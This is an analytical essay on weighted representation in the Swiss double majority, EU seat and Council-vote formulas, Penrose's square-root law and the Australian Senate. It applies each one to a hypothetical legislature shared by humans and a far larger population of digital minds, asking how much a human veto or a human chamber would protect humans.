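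On 30 September 2026, the Council of States rejected the government's proposal by 23 votes to 17, with 3 abstentions, according to cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*. It then voted for an exceptional referendum on the EU package, requiring majorities of both the people and the cantons, and for its committee's amendment. One opponent called the decision pure political calculation, and another a schoolboy's trick.

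Two committees of the National Council, the larger chamber, have since disagreed over whether the EU package should require a cantonal majority. cash.ch's *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für EU-Paket* reports that the committee on political institutions voted 14 to 11 for the requirement on 16 November. The foreign affairs committee, which leads on the bill, voted 15 to 10 against it two days later, according to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*. The full chamber is due to debate the question in December, and the Swiss will probably not vote on the agreements until 2028.

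The first of those committees also rejected a compromise based on the Kompass initiative, a proposal by campaigners to require a cantonal majority for treaties of this kind. The Swiss would have voted on the initiative first and then used whichever rule won. But the initiative is a constitutional amendment and itself needs both majorities, so this procedure would have favoured the simple popular majority. There is no neutral way to choose between the two rules, because any vote on the question has to use one of them.

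A human veto limited to certain subjects would face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to decide which bills it covered. In Switzerland both chambers take part in that decision, and one of them represents the cantons. If an almost entirely digital legislature made the decision, the human veto would cover only the bills that the digital members allowed.

### Proposals for reform, and the defence

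Critics of the rule have proposed giving large cantons more votes or giving each half-canton a full vote. Basel-Stadt, a half-canton, has about five times as many people as Uri but half as many votes. Other proposals would let the popular vote prevail unless two thirds of the cantons opposed it, or whenever the popular majority was large enough.

These changes would have affected the ten cases in the table very differently. If the cantons had needed a two-thirds majority to block a proposal, nine of the ten would have passed, and only the 1955 initiative would still have failed. If 55 per cent of voters could have overridden the cantons, only the finance proposal of 1970 would have passed. The proposals of 2013 and 2020 would still have failed if half-cantons had had full votes.

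Any such reform would be a constitutional amendment requiring the consent of most cantons, including some that would lose by it, so it is unlikely. Small cantons are still less secure than small American states. A majority of voters and twelve other cantons could legally halve Uri's vote without Uri's consent, whereas Article V protects Wyoming from such a change.

Defenders of the rule usually begin with federalism. The cantons existed before the federal state and keep every power that the constitution does not transfer to it. Most amendments that extend federal power reduce theirs, so it is reasonable to ask for their consent. Most of the proposals in the table were of this type, but the argument fits the business initiative and the 1955 initiative on tenants and consumers much less well. It would justify requiring a cantonal majority for amendments that shift power between the federal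 government and the cantons, and only a popular majority for the rest.

A second defence is that the rule protects minorities. It protects people in small cantons, but most of them speak German, the country's majority language. The six mainly French-speaking cantons and Ticino have 7 of the 23 cantonal votes, too few to block anything alone, and in 2013 they were on the losing side. The Catholic cantons were in the same position after 1848. For reliable protection under the rule, a group needs half the cantonal votes or dependable allies.

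The strongest argument for the rule is that it requires sweeping change to have support in many places, while allowing new alliances to form. Zurich and Geneva may lose one vote together and oppose each other in the next. No canton is always in the minority, and a government that loses can change its text and win over two or three cantons, as happened in 1874 and 1990. If humans and digital minds were the only two units, there would be no third to win over. The Swiss experience therefore gives little idea of how a human veto would work if the two populations disagreed about something fundamental.

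### Missouri's eight districts

Voters in Missouri considered a much stricter rule. Citizens there can propose state constitutional amendments by petition, and a simple majority of voters is enough to pass them. Amendment 4, on the ballot in August 2026, would have required a petitioned amendment to win in all eight of the state's congressional districts. ABC News' *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments* (2026) described it as the most demanding such rule in the country.

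Congressional districts within a state have equal populations, so the measure would not have given extra weight to voters in small units. But it would have required an amendment to win a majority in every district. With equal turnout, just over half the voters in a single district, about 6.3 per cent of the state's voters, could have defeated an amendment that everybody else supported. This blocking minority is smaller than the Swiss rule allows even in theory, and far more plausible, because opponents would need to win in only one district.

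The districts are also less plausible as units than the Swiss cantons because they have no governments and no powers to lose, and the state legislature draws their boundaries. In 2025 it redrew them to help Republican candidates. Under Amendment 4, the legislature could have influenced which voters held a veto over citizens' proposals, many of which are meant to overrule the legislature.

KBIA's *Missouri voters support Amendment 6* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of voters rejected the measure. In November the same electorate approved Amendment 6, which began as a citizens' petition and writes the existing simple-majority rule into the state constitution. It passed by 60 per cent to 40, according to KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026). To change a measure that voters have passed by petition, legislators now need 80 per cent of both houses and then the voters'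 approval. Opponents of Amendment 6 complained that this would make even necessary corrections nearly impossible.

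## The case for weights between equality and proportion: the European Union

Germany has 96 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament, and Malta has six. If seats followed population exactly, Germany would have about 134 and Malta one. If every country had the same number, each would have about 27. Supporters of such intermediate weights think small units deserve more than a proportionate share but less than an equal one.

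One argument for intermediate weights is that a very small delegation can do only part of its job. A single Maltese member could not represent both the government's voters and the opposition's, or follow more than a few committees. Five more seats largely solve that problem, and each seat after that adds less. A small country can therefore have a good claim to extra seats, but not to as many as Germany. Another argument is that the EU's member states are equal in international law and its citizens are equal as voters, so a fair rule should give some weight to both.

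Neither argument establishes how much extra weight is right. The same reasoning could justify giving Malta four seats or twelve. European governments have mostly settled the number by bargaining, although mathematicians have offered them formulas.

### Seats in the Parliament

Article 14 of the Treaty on European Union (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) limits the European Parliament to 750 members plus its President. Each country has between six and 96 seats, and the representation of citizens must be "degressively proportional". The European Council (2023) defined that phrase when it fixed the seats for 2024–2029. Under its definition, a larger population entitles a country to more seats, but each of its members of Parliament must represent more people than a member from a smaller country does, before rounding to whole seats.

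Germany has about 83.6 million inhabitants, or 870,000 per seat, while Malta has about 574,000, or 96,000 per seat. A Maltese resident therefore has about nine times as much representation as a German one. If the two countries had equal delegations, the ratio would be about 146 to one.

### The Cambridge Compromise

In 2011 the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee asked a group of mathematicians and a political scientist for a formula that would end the "political bartering" over seats. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, recommended what became known as the Cambridge Compromise. Every country starts with five seats and receives the rest in proportion to its population, up to the limit of 96. A country with population *p* has

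min(5 + *p*/*d*, 96) seats, rounded up,

where *d* is the number of inhabitants per additional seat. Officials would adjust *d* until the total matched the size of the house. For 751 seats and the 27 members of 2011, which included Britain but not Croatia, *d* was 819,000.

| Country | Population | 5 + *p*/*d* | Seats under the formula | Seats at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81.8 million | 104.9 | 96 | 99 |
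| France | 64.7 million | 84.02 | 85 | 74 |
| Poland | 38.2 million | 51.6 | 52 | 51 |
| Hungary | 10.0 million | 17.2 | 18 | 22 |
| Malta | 0.4 million | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Rounding up gives even the smallest country six seats. The group also considered a base of six with ordinary rounding, but Malta would then have gained a seventh seat if its population had grown by only 8,000.

The group also had to fix the definition of degressive proportionality, because whole seats can make it impossible to satisfy. If Greece, Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which each had between 10 and 11.3 million people in 2011, shared 105 seats, each would have 21. A 106th seat would have to go to Greece, the largest, since no smaller country may have more seats than a larger one. But a Greek member would then represent about 514,000 people and a Belgian member 516,000, which breaks the rule that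 members from larger countries must represent more people. The solution was to apply the test before rounding, as the European Council's present definition does.

Governments have been less willing to adopt the formula itself. Sixteen of the 27 countries would have lost seats, including nearly all the middle-sized ones, while France would have gained eleven and Britain and Spain eight each. The European Council must fix the seats unanimously, so any country losing seats could have blocked the change. Grimmett (2011) records in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* that the committee had told the group to ignore existing allocations, and that the politicians then shelved the mathematical approach.

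Mathematicians tried to make later versions easier to accept. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) describes a version in which no country would lose seats. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011) raises each population to a power slightly below one before sharing out the seats, which narrows the gap between large and middle-sized countries. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) reports that the committee considered four methods in January 2017 and accepted none.

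Britain's departure in 2020 then gave governments an easier option, and they shared 27 of its 73 seats among other countries without taking seats from any. When they bargained again in 2023, the Parliament proposed 716 seats, and the governments added two for France and one each for Belgium and Poland, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement in EU Council on European Parliament chamber set at 720 MEPs*.

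Andrew Duff, a former member of the Parliament who worked on the 2011 proposal, writes in Verfassungsblog's *In Search of a Methodical Approach to Seat Apportionment* (2024) that a power-weighted formula with four base seats would move only seven seats from the present allocation. Large losses therefore no longer explain the delay. At a workshop in February 2024, the committee's members pressed the mathematicians to agree on a single proposal so that no politician would have to choose. The European Council has asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026.

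### Voting in the Council

The Council, where each government has one minister, must also approve most EU laws. It decides most ordinary legislation by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the countries (15 of the present 27), together containing at least 65% of the EU's population. This is a double majority like the Swiss one, but with higher thresholds and governments voting instead of citizens.

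To limit blocking by large countries, a further rule lets countries with more than 35% of the population stop a proposal only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% but cannot block a proposal by themselves. Small countries can block by number instead. If the thirteen smallest all oppose a law, only fourteen countries remain, one too few to pass it. Those thirteen have about 43 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, so governments representing less than a tenth of the population could stop a law, though such a varied group would rarely agree.

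Every government still has a veto over taxation, most foreign policy and treaty changes. Small countries have accepted unequal weight in ordinary lawmaking but kept equal weight on the questions they consider most sensitive.

### Penrose's square-root law

In 1946, the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published an argument that leads to specific weights between equality and proportion. It applies to a council in which each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of affecting the council's decision, whatever the size of their country.

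1. A citizen affects the country's position only if the other votes there are tied. If everyone else votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie among *N* voters is about √(2/π*N*). It is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with a hundred million. A population a hundred times larger makes a tie only ten times less likely, because the usual gap between yes and no votes grows with the square root of the number of voters.
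2. The country affects the council's decision only if its vote changes the result there. The chance of that is the country's voting power.
3. A citizen's influence on the council is the first chance multiplied by the second.
4. For that product to be equal everywhere, a country's voting power must rise with the square root of its population.

A country of 100 million should therefore have ten times the power of a country of one million. A citizen of the large country would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the small one if the countries had equal votes, and ten times the influence if power were proportional to population.

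Weights alone do not determine power. If three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs more than half, any two can pass it, so the member with two votes is as powerful as the others. *Invariably Suboptimal* (Kirsch and Langner, 2008) describes the plan that the Kraków academics Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed for the Council in 2004. It gives each country a weight equal to the square root of its population and sets the threshold for passing a law so that power closely matches weight. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) puts that threshold at 61.5% for 27 countries. The plan gives the largest countries more power than they had under the Treaty of Nice, which was then in force, and less than they have under the Treaty of Lisbon. Journalists therefore called it the Jagiellonian Compromise, after Słomczyński's university.

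Kirsch and Langner calculated that changing the threshold alone would leave both treaties' rules far from Penrose's ideal. Poland's government campaigned for square-root weights in 2007, under the slogan "the square root or death", but secured only a delay in introducing the present rule. Small members like adding a separate requirement for many countries to agree, but *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) finds that the fairest threshold under such a requirement is so high that the Council could seldom pass anything.

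The weakest part of Penrose's argument is the assumption that people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. Voters in one country watch the same news and share an economy, so their opinions move together. If a whole country leans one way on one issue and the other way on the next, the typical margin between its yes and no votes grows in proportion to its population, and the argument then supports weights proportional to population instead of its square root. Copies of a single digital mind would be even more likely to vote alike than people who share a country.

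### The German court's objection

In June 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could ratify the Treaty of Lisbon once the German parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. The court also criticized the European Parliament, noting that a voter in a small country could have about twelve times the weight of a voter in a large one. It observed that federal states tolerate such inequality in a second chamber but not in the chamber that represents the people. It concluded that the European Parliament represents the peoples of the member states rather than a single European people, and that its inequality was acceptable only while the EU's powers remained limited.

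One reply is that the Parliament is only half of the legislature. Germany has 13% of the seats there, but its full 19% share of the EU's population counts in Council votes. The European Council's 2023 decision takes this approach, treating the seat rule as part of wider arrangements that include Council voting. But this compensates Germany as a state more than it compensates individual Germans, because someone who voted against the government in Berlin gains nothing when that government's minister carries more weight.

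Theorists who see the EU as a union of several peoples can reply that equal votes for individuals are the wrong test for it. With this reply, they accept the court's description and deny only that it is a criticism.

Duff argues in Verfassungsblog's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that bartering over seats weakens the Parliament's legitimacy before constitutional courts, especially Germany's. A formula would make the distribution of seats less arbitrary but not much more equal. Under the Cambridge figures, a German member would have represented 852,000 people and a Maltese member 69,000, again a ratio of about twelve to one.

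Manuel Müller's proposal in the European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) deals with the inequality more directly. Countries would keep degressive allocations, and European parties would receive additional seats to bring their totals closer to their shares of the EU-wide vote. Small countries would still have more members than their populations justify, but this would affect the balance between parties less. A similar system could reconcile extra seats for humans with equal votes, but only on questions that divided parties with both human and digital supporters.

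The judges' distinction is a problem for anyone who thinks a weighted share is the most modest guarantee humans could ask for. Extra human seats in a shared popular chamber are the kind of inequality the court thought a federal state could not accept. A separate human chamber would give humans far more power, yet it looks more like the second chambers the court was willing to tolerate.

### Proposals since 2025

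The prospect of new members has reopened these questions. Subotić and Dimitrov (2026), in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*, estimate that six Western Balkan countries would receive 62 seats at present rates. That would bring the Parliament to 782 seats, 31 above the limit. Earlier accession treaties suspended the limit until the next election, but from 2029 existing member states would have to give up seats. In their simulation, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland each lose two or three seats, and many small countries lose none. They expect bargaining to decide the actual allocation, since there are infinitely many degressive ones.

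*Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations*, a resolution the European Parliament passed in October 2025, called for a new definition of the qualified majority that would better balance large and small countries, and for governments to consider Council votes and parliamentary seats together. The Parliament had already proposed in 2023 that a qualified majority should require 60% of countries with 60% of the population. With 27 members, a law would need 17 countries instead of 15, so 11 could block it by number. Blocking by population would take more than 40% instead of 35%. Both changes would shift power towards small countries.

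Duff suggests a formula that would take some seats from middle-sized countries, combined with square-root voting in the Council, which would give them more influence there. He also wants to make it easier to replace national vetoes with majority voting. Every government must now agree to such a switch, but he would require only four fifths of them, representing two thirds of the population. That reform is itself a treaty change, which every member would have to ratify.

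The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its own plans on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*, it favours more majority voting within the existing treaties, on subjects such as sanctions and tax fraud. Future accession treaties might also let the EU suspend a new member's Council votes after serious backsliding. 24 Chasa's *5 държави от ЕС предлагат предпазни механизми за бъдещите членки на евроблока* reports that in June, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had called for a debate on temporarily limiting new members' votes, especially on decisions that need unanimity.

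### Humans and digital minds under each formula

If the two populations in the running example each formed a unit, proportional representation would give humans about 0.1% of the seats. Under the square-root rule, a population a thousand times larger has about 31.6 times the weight, so humans would have 1/(1 + 31.6), or about 3%. With five base seats each in a 720-seat house, the other 710 would follow population, and the human share of those would be 0.7 of a seat. Rounding up gives humans six seats, just under 1%. (This leaves out the cap of 96, since two units subject to it could never fill the house.)

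The order changes if the digital population keeps growing. With *r* digital minds for every human, the human share is 1/(1 + √*r*) under square-root weighting and 1/(1 + *r*) under proportional weighting. Both shares fall towards zero as *r* rises, the proportional one faster, while base seats do not depend on *r*.

| Digital minds per human | Proportional share | Square-root share | Share with five base seats |
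|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.003% | 0.8% |

The square-root share drops below the base share at roughly 14,000 digital minds per human. Four more doublings from the running example would be enough to reach that ratio, which would take four years at one doubling a year. A group that expects to keep shrinking as a fraction of the population is safer with a modest fixed base than with a generous formula that depends on population.

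The size of the base is much harder to justify than its form. Grimmett and colleagues chose five because the treaty minimum was six and the EU had 27 members. They also discussed a sliding base of 135 seats divided by the number of members. If humans were one of only two members, each member would have a base of 67.5 seats, and humans would have about 9% of the house instead of 0.8%. With a thousand members, each would have a base of about an eighth of a seat.

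None of these shares would give humans much power against a united digital majority. If all 720 members voted and a bill needed 361 votes, six human members could change the result only if 355 to 360 digital members supported it. With the 22 seats that the square-root rule implies, the range would be 339 to 360. In a council of two delegates under the Jagiellonian Compromise, humans would have no power, because the digital delegate's 97% of the weight would exceed the 61.5% threshold.

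The Council's present rule would give humans a veto over every law, as any double majority does when there are only two units. But if the requirement that at least four countries must oppose a law to block it were copied word for word, it would cancel that veto, because there would never be four units to oppose anything.

Malta's six seats are secure because the treaty guarantees them and nobody can amend it without Malta's consent. Human base seats would need the same protection.

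## Do members of an equal chamber vote for their unit? The Australian Senate

Guaranteed seats protect a unit only if the people who hold them vote in its interests. When six British colonies in Australia planned a federation in the 1890s, delegates from the less populous ones demanded equal numbers of senators as protection against New South Wales and Victoria. A few fellow delegates replied that senators would side with their parties instead of their states. The Senate first met in 1901, so there is more than a century of evidence on how senators vote.

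### What the small colonies demanded

Delegates drafted Australia's constitution at two conventions, in 1891 and 1897–98. Both chose the American pattern of one house based on population and one with equal numbers from each state, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Origins of the Senate*. Samuel Griffith, the premier of Queensland, said in 1891 that the only possible compromise was to give the states' house an absolute veto over anything most states opposed. The small colonies' threat to stay out was more credible than Delaware's in 1787, because no military or economic emergency forced them to unite. New Zealand sent delegates to the 1891 convention but never joined.

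Henry Higgins and Isaac Isaacs, two lawyers from Victoria, objected to equal representation. Higgins asked why 160,000 Tasmanians should have as large a voice in the Senate as the much larger population of New South Wales. Isaacs thought the small colonies' fears were groundless but still considered equal representation a necessity, according to the Thames Star's *The Federal Convention*. In April 1897, according to the press report *Federal Convention*, he called it absurd to give 153,000 Western Australians the same representation as 1.3 million people in New South Wales. He supported equal representation again in September because the small colonies would not join without it, though he said Victoria would want other principles in return. The convention then affirmed it by 41 votes to 5, and *The Federal Convention*, a report from Sydney, lists Higgins among the five.

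The hardest part of the bargain concerned money. The colonies already had responsible government, the British system in which ministers hold office only while the lower house supports them. A government cannot function without money, so a Senate that refused to approve spending could bring down ministers whom the lower house still supported. Winthrop Hackett of Western Australia warned that either responsible government would kill federation or federation would kill responsible government.

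Frederick Holder of South Australia wanted the Senate to have full financial powers, since equal seats in an inferior house would be worthless to a small state. Joseph Carruthers of New South Wales thought it intolerable that the two large colonies should provide most of the money and let a minority control financial policy. In April 1897 George Reid, the premier of New South Wales, proposed that the Senate should be unable to amend money bills. His side won by two votes, according to a newspaper commentary, *The Adelaide Convention*. Even at the convention, then, delegates did not vote strictly by colony. The two large colonies had only 20 of the 50 delegates, so Reid needed help from small-colony delegates to limit the power of a chamber in which their colonies would have equal seats.

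The Senate kept the power to reject a money bill outright. Richard Baker of South Australia compared this to a fort with one big gun, so powerful that the defenders hardly dared to fire it. Most delegates seem to have trusted that the Senate would not use this power, even though Victoria's upper house had refused to vote its government money four times between 1865 and 1877, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Original intent and expectations*.

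### Deakin's prediction

These arguments assumed that senators would act for their states. In an 1898 speech included in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Resource Sheet 2*, the Victorian critic Bryan O'Loghlen complained that 18 senators representing 600,000 people could outvote the representatives of 2.4 million. His arithmetic was right, but the imbalance mattered only if those 18 senators voted together.

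John Macrossan of Queensland had already said in 1891 that senators would vote as members of parties rather than for their states. Alfred Deakin of Victoria, a future prime minister, developed the point in 1897. He said that every colony already contained liberals and conservatives, and that after federation each group would combine with its counterparts elsewhere. Politics would then be "a question of liberal or conservative", regardless of the size of states. He added that the two houses would clash only when different parties controlled them.

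The *South Australian Register* had made a milder version of the argument that March, in an article reprinted in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Resource Sheet 3*. It suggested that Tasmania might often side with Victoria, and Queensland with New South Wales. Most delegates still expected the main divisions to be between states.

### The rules they wrote

Section 7 of the Constitution requires the six original states to have equal numbers of senators, directly elected by each state's voters. Parliament may change the number, now twelve per state, but cannot reduce it below six. Section 24 requires the House of Representatives to have, as nearly as practicable, twice as many members as the Senate. This link stops Parliament from diluting senators' influence by enlarging only the House. Adding two senators per state would also require adding about 24 members to the House. Voters refused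 to remove the link in a 1967 referendum.

Section 53 of the Constitution gives the Senate the same power as the House over most bills. Taxing and spending bills must start in the House, and the Senate cannot amend those that impose taxes or pay for the ordinary annual services of government. But it can ask the House to change them and reject them if the House refuses, so a determined Senate majority loses little by being unable to amend them itself.

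Section 57 covers deadlocks between the two houses. If the Senate blocks a bill from the House, the House may pass it again after three months. If the Senate blocks it a second time, the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, may dissolve both houses for an election (a double dissolution). If the new Senate also blocks the bill, the Governor-General may call a joint sitting, where the bill needs an absolute majority of the members of both houses. With 150 House members and 75 senators, for example, 113 votes would be enough, so a government with 90 House members would need only 23 senators.

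The small colonies had feared that any way of breaking deadlocks would favour the large ones. A joint sitting would be a far greater threat to a human chamber. If its 500 members sat with a population-based chamber of 999 digital representatives and one human, the digital members would win 999 to 501 whenever the two groups voted on opposite sides.

Section 128 of the Australian Constitution requires constitutional amendments to win a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. An amendment that reduces a state's proportionate representation in either house also needs a majority in that state. The state's own voters therefore decide whether to consent, whereas Article V of the American Constitution does not specify who gives a state's consent to losing its equal suffrage in the Senate.

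### A house of parties

Deakin's prediction came true within about a decade. The Australian Labor Party required its members of parliament to vote as the party's meeting decided, and its main opponents merged in 1909 and adopted similar discipline. That year the Senate passed a constitutional amendment on federal grants to the states largely on party lines, although it would have transferred substantial power from the states to the federal government. Hutchison's 1983 study, cited in the Parliament of Australia account, found only about 20 occasions since 1901 when a reaction to legislation had clearly been about states' rights and not party.

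The voting system reinforced party control. Until 1949 the party that won most votes in a state usually took all the seats at stake there, and after the 1946 election Labor held 33 of the 36 Senate seats. Between 1910 and 1949 governments lacked a Senate majority for only two brief periods. A chamber the government controls gives small states no separate protection from the government.

Parliament introduced proportional representation within each state for the 1949 election. A state now normally elects six of its twelve senators at a time, so a candidate needs about a seventh of the state's vote to win. Small parties and independents began to win seats, and governments usually did not control the chamber. The Senate became a much stronger check on ministers, but ministers mostly had to bargain with other parties, whose members came from both large and small states.

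Proportional representation did give a few senators a chance to bargain for their states. In 2009 Nick Xenophon, an independent from South Australia, voted for the government's economic stimulus after it agreed to bring forward spending on the Murray–Darling river system, which supplies much of his state's water. In 2019 Jacqui Lambie of Tasmania supported tax cuts while seeking relief from her state's public housing debt, and the federal government later wrote off about A$157 million. Both had leverage because the larger parties needed their votes and neither belonged to a party that could overrule them.

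Small-state senators in the main parties made a more modest claim, telling Cody (1996) that equal numbers gave their states more weight in party meetings. They would be unlikely to say otherwise, and Cody concluded that their states gained very little.

The Parliament of Australia's *The Senate and its constitutional role* gives a better defence of equal seats. It denies that the founders meant senators to vote in state groups, and argues that equal seats ensure a legislative majority has support across the country. In 2025 New South Wales and Victoria elected 84 of the 150 House members, enough to control that chamber without any seats elsewhere. They have only 24 of the 76 senators, so a Senate majority needs at least 15 from other places. Equal seats therefore give a party a reason to care about small states such as Tasmania, even if its senators always vote with the party.

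This is a fair account of how the Senate can help small states today, though it isn't what Griffith and Holder hoped for. They expected senators to defend their states. The incentive is also weaker than it looks from the seat numbers, because a large party can usually count on two of Tasmania's six seats at an ordinary election and so competes for perhaps one more.

### The supply crisis of 1975

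In October 1975 the Senate used the power that Baker had compared to a big gun. Gough Whitlam's Labor government controlled the House but not the Senate. At the 1974 election, Labor had won 29 of the 60 Senate seats, as had the opposition Liberal and Country parties together, and one of the other two senators joined the Liberals early in 1975.

Two vacancies then changed the balance. Under section 15, a state's parliament chose a replacement when one of its senators died or resigned. By custom it chose someone from the same party, so that a vacancy did not change the result of an election. In February 1975 Lionel Murphy, a Labor senator from New South Wales, left to join the High Court. The state's Liberal government broke the custom by having an independent, Cleaver Bunton, take his place. In June Bertie Milliner, a Labor senator from Queensland, died. The Queensland parliament rejected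 Labor's nominee and chose Albert Field, a party member who openly opposed Whitlam.

Bunton sided with Labor over the budget, but a legal challenge kept Field out of the chamber from the start of October, which left the opposition with 30 of the 59 senators who could vote. If Labor's nominee had held Field's seat, a motion to delay the budget would have tied and failed. The budget would still have needed a majority to pass, but some opposition senators were reluctant to reject it outright.

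On 15 October the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, announced that his senators would withhold supply, the money that parliament votes to run the government, until Whitlam called an election. He cited a scandal over the government's attempts to borrow abroad. The next day the Senate deferred the budget bills, so it could still pass them quickly if Whitlam gave way. The House insisted on them, and the Senate deferred them again. The government expected to run short of money around the end of November.

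Whitlam maintained that a government answered only to the House. Sir John Kerr, the Governor-General, believed that a prime minister who could not obtain supply had to call a general election or resign. Chief Justice Garfield Barwick advised Kerr that he could dismiss a prime minister who did neither. John Quick and Robert Garran had set out the same reasoning in their 1901 commentary on the Constitution, where they attributed to Griffith's side the view that the states' house could withdraw its confidence from a government by refusing supply.

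On 11 November Whitlam went to Kerr to request an election for half the Senate. Kerr dismissed him and appointed Fraser, who had agreed to obtain supply and call a general election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon, before Labor's senators had learned of the dismissal. The House then voted that it had no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both houses. He relied on 21 other bills that the Senate had blocked twice, because the budget bills had not been through the three-month wait in section 57. Fraser won the December election by a wide margin.

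The crisis was about which party should govern. Each side had senators from all six states, and the small states had no common position. State governments affected the outcome by filling the two vacancies, but they acted as Labor's opponents, and one of them governed the most populous state.

In May 1977 voters amended section 15 of the Constitution so that a replacement must come from the departed senator's party. The amendment won 73 per cent of the vote and all six states. It was the Constitution's first mention of political parties, and it appeared in a section about seats that the founders had created to represent states. The Senate's power to refuse supply did not change.

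A second proposal that day would have required elections for the two houses to be held at the same time. Fraser's government put it forward, Labor supported it, and 62 per cent of voters agreed, but it failed because Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania voted against it. Opponents had warned that it would weaken the Senate. The result suggests that voters can protect their unit in a direct vote when their representatives would not.

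### Federal money for small American states

American parties have traditionally had looser discipline than Australian ones, and American senators compete for money for their states. In *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999), Lee and Oppenheimer compared senators from large and small states on their contact with voters, their fundraising and their tactics in the chamber. They examined whether senators held out on key votes and how a sample of federal grant formulas fared in disputes between the House and Senate. They found that state population affected all these parts of a senator's work, and that less populous states consistently received more federal money per head.

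Lee (2000), in *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics*, explains how this can happen. Every senator's vote counts equally towards passing a bill, but some votes cost less to win. A grant of $100 per resident might win over a state's two senators, and it costs about $60 million in Wyoming but nearly $4 billion in California. Someone assembling a majority therefore has good reason to start with the small states. Lee tested the idea on the transport bills of 1991 and 1997–98 and found that the final terms were closer to what small-state senators wanted.

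Lee's earlier article, *Representation and public policy* (1998), used 350 observations of states over time. It found that most distributive programmes benefited a majority of states, and that over-represented states tended to receive more per head. This advantage was clearest in programmes that gave officials little discretion over who received the money.

Later work disputes the size of the effect. *Do Small States Get More Federal Monies?* (2009) examines federal spending from 1978 to 2002 and argues that earlier studies confused the effects of small populations with those of slow growth. A fixed grant of $1 billion a year gives a state of one million people $1,000 per resident. If the population grows to 1.25 million before anyone adjusts the grant, the amount falls to $800 per resident. Growth also makes the state less over-represented in the Senate, so a researcher could wrongly attribute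 the drop to its reduced Senate weight. *Why do small states receive more federal money?* covers the same period and finds that controlling for population growth gives more reasonable estimates of the small-state advantage.

These results make the large estimates doubtful, but Lee's evidence from the transport bills does not depend only on those estimates. Equal seats are most likely to help a unit when legislators are dividing money among places, because a senator who is loyal to a party can still demand a road for their own unit, and the party may not object.

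### Who wins Senate votes

Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, examined every recorded vote in the US Senate from 1789 to 2022, crediting each senator with half their state's population. In just under 12 per cent of the votes, the side with more senators represented fewer people. The proportion was 2 per cent in 2013–14, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and nearly 40 per cent in 2017–18, when Republicans did.

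Evans found that such votes became more common when divisions were close and when the majority party represented less of the population. Growing inequality between state populations had no detectable effect by itself. This result is limited because state populations change slowly from one Congress to the next and his margin of error leaves room for a sizeable effect. But the effect was also statistically insignificant when he compared levels of inequality instead of changes.

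Johnson and Miller (2022), in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, reweighted 804 major votes from 1961 to 2019, using weights that reflect population more closely but still favour small states. By Evans's account, more than 17 per cent of the outcomes would have changed, mostly to the Democrats' benefit, and the effects were strongest on divisive subjects such as gun control and abortion. Johnson (LSE, 2022) notes that populous states tend to be more urban, racially diverse, unionised and Democratic. Evans objects that a Senate with different weights would also have had a different agenda, and perhaps a different party in control, so the reweighted results can't show what would have happened.

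Both studies show that equal seats can change results even when senators vote by party. Equal seats benefit the party that is stronger in small states, and small states that support the other party lose. When the Senate passed a large tax cut in 2017, the senators who voted against it represented most Americans. Delaware and Vermont, two of the smallest states, were on the losing side with California, while Wyoming was on the winning side with Texas. Senators from the slave states did defend a common interest before the Civil War, as Madison had expected, but that interest had little to do with the size of their states.

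Evans also found that these results occurred in only 3 per cent of Senate votes on whole bills since 1945. They were more common on amendments and procedural motions, which often determine what a bill contains or whether it reaches a final vote. A study limited to the laws a human chamber passed or rejected could miss most of the chamber's influence.

### Human members and digital parties

Deakin's argument applies to humans as much as to Tasmanians. People would still disagree about taxes, religion and the environment after digital minds got the vote, and some digital minds would agree with each side. Mixed parties would probably form, particularly since a party would need support from both groups to control both a human chamber and a population-based one.

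Party discipline could then give digital politicians control of the human veto. Suppose a mixed party holds 600 of the 999 digital seats in the population-based chamber and 300 of the 500 seats in the human chamber. If all 900 of the party's legislators must vote as the majority of them decides, the 600 digital members can determine the party's position by themselves. The human chamber could pass a bill by 300 votes to 200 even if every human member privately opposed it.

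Human members would have one protection that Tasmania's senators lack, because a party can win a Senate majority without Tasmania but could not win a human chamber without human voters. A party that forced its members to vote against human interests on a question nearly all humans cared about, such as their physical safety, would risk losing the chamber at the next election. That risk would be a strong deterrent if voters could reverse the damage, but a weak one if the law let a digital majority take control of the power supply or changed who could vote.

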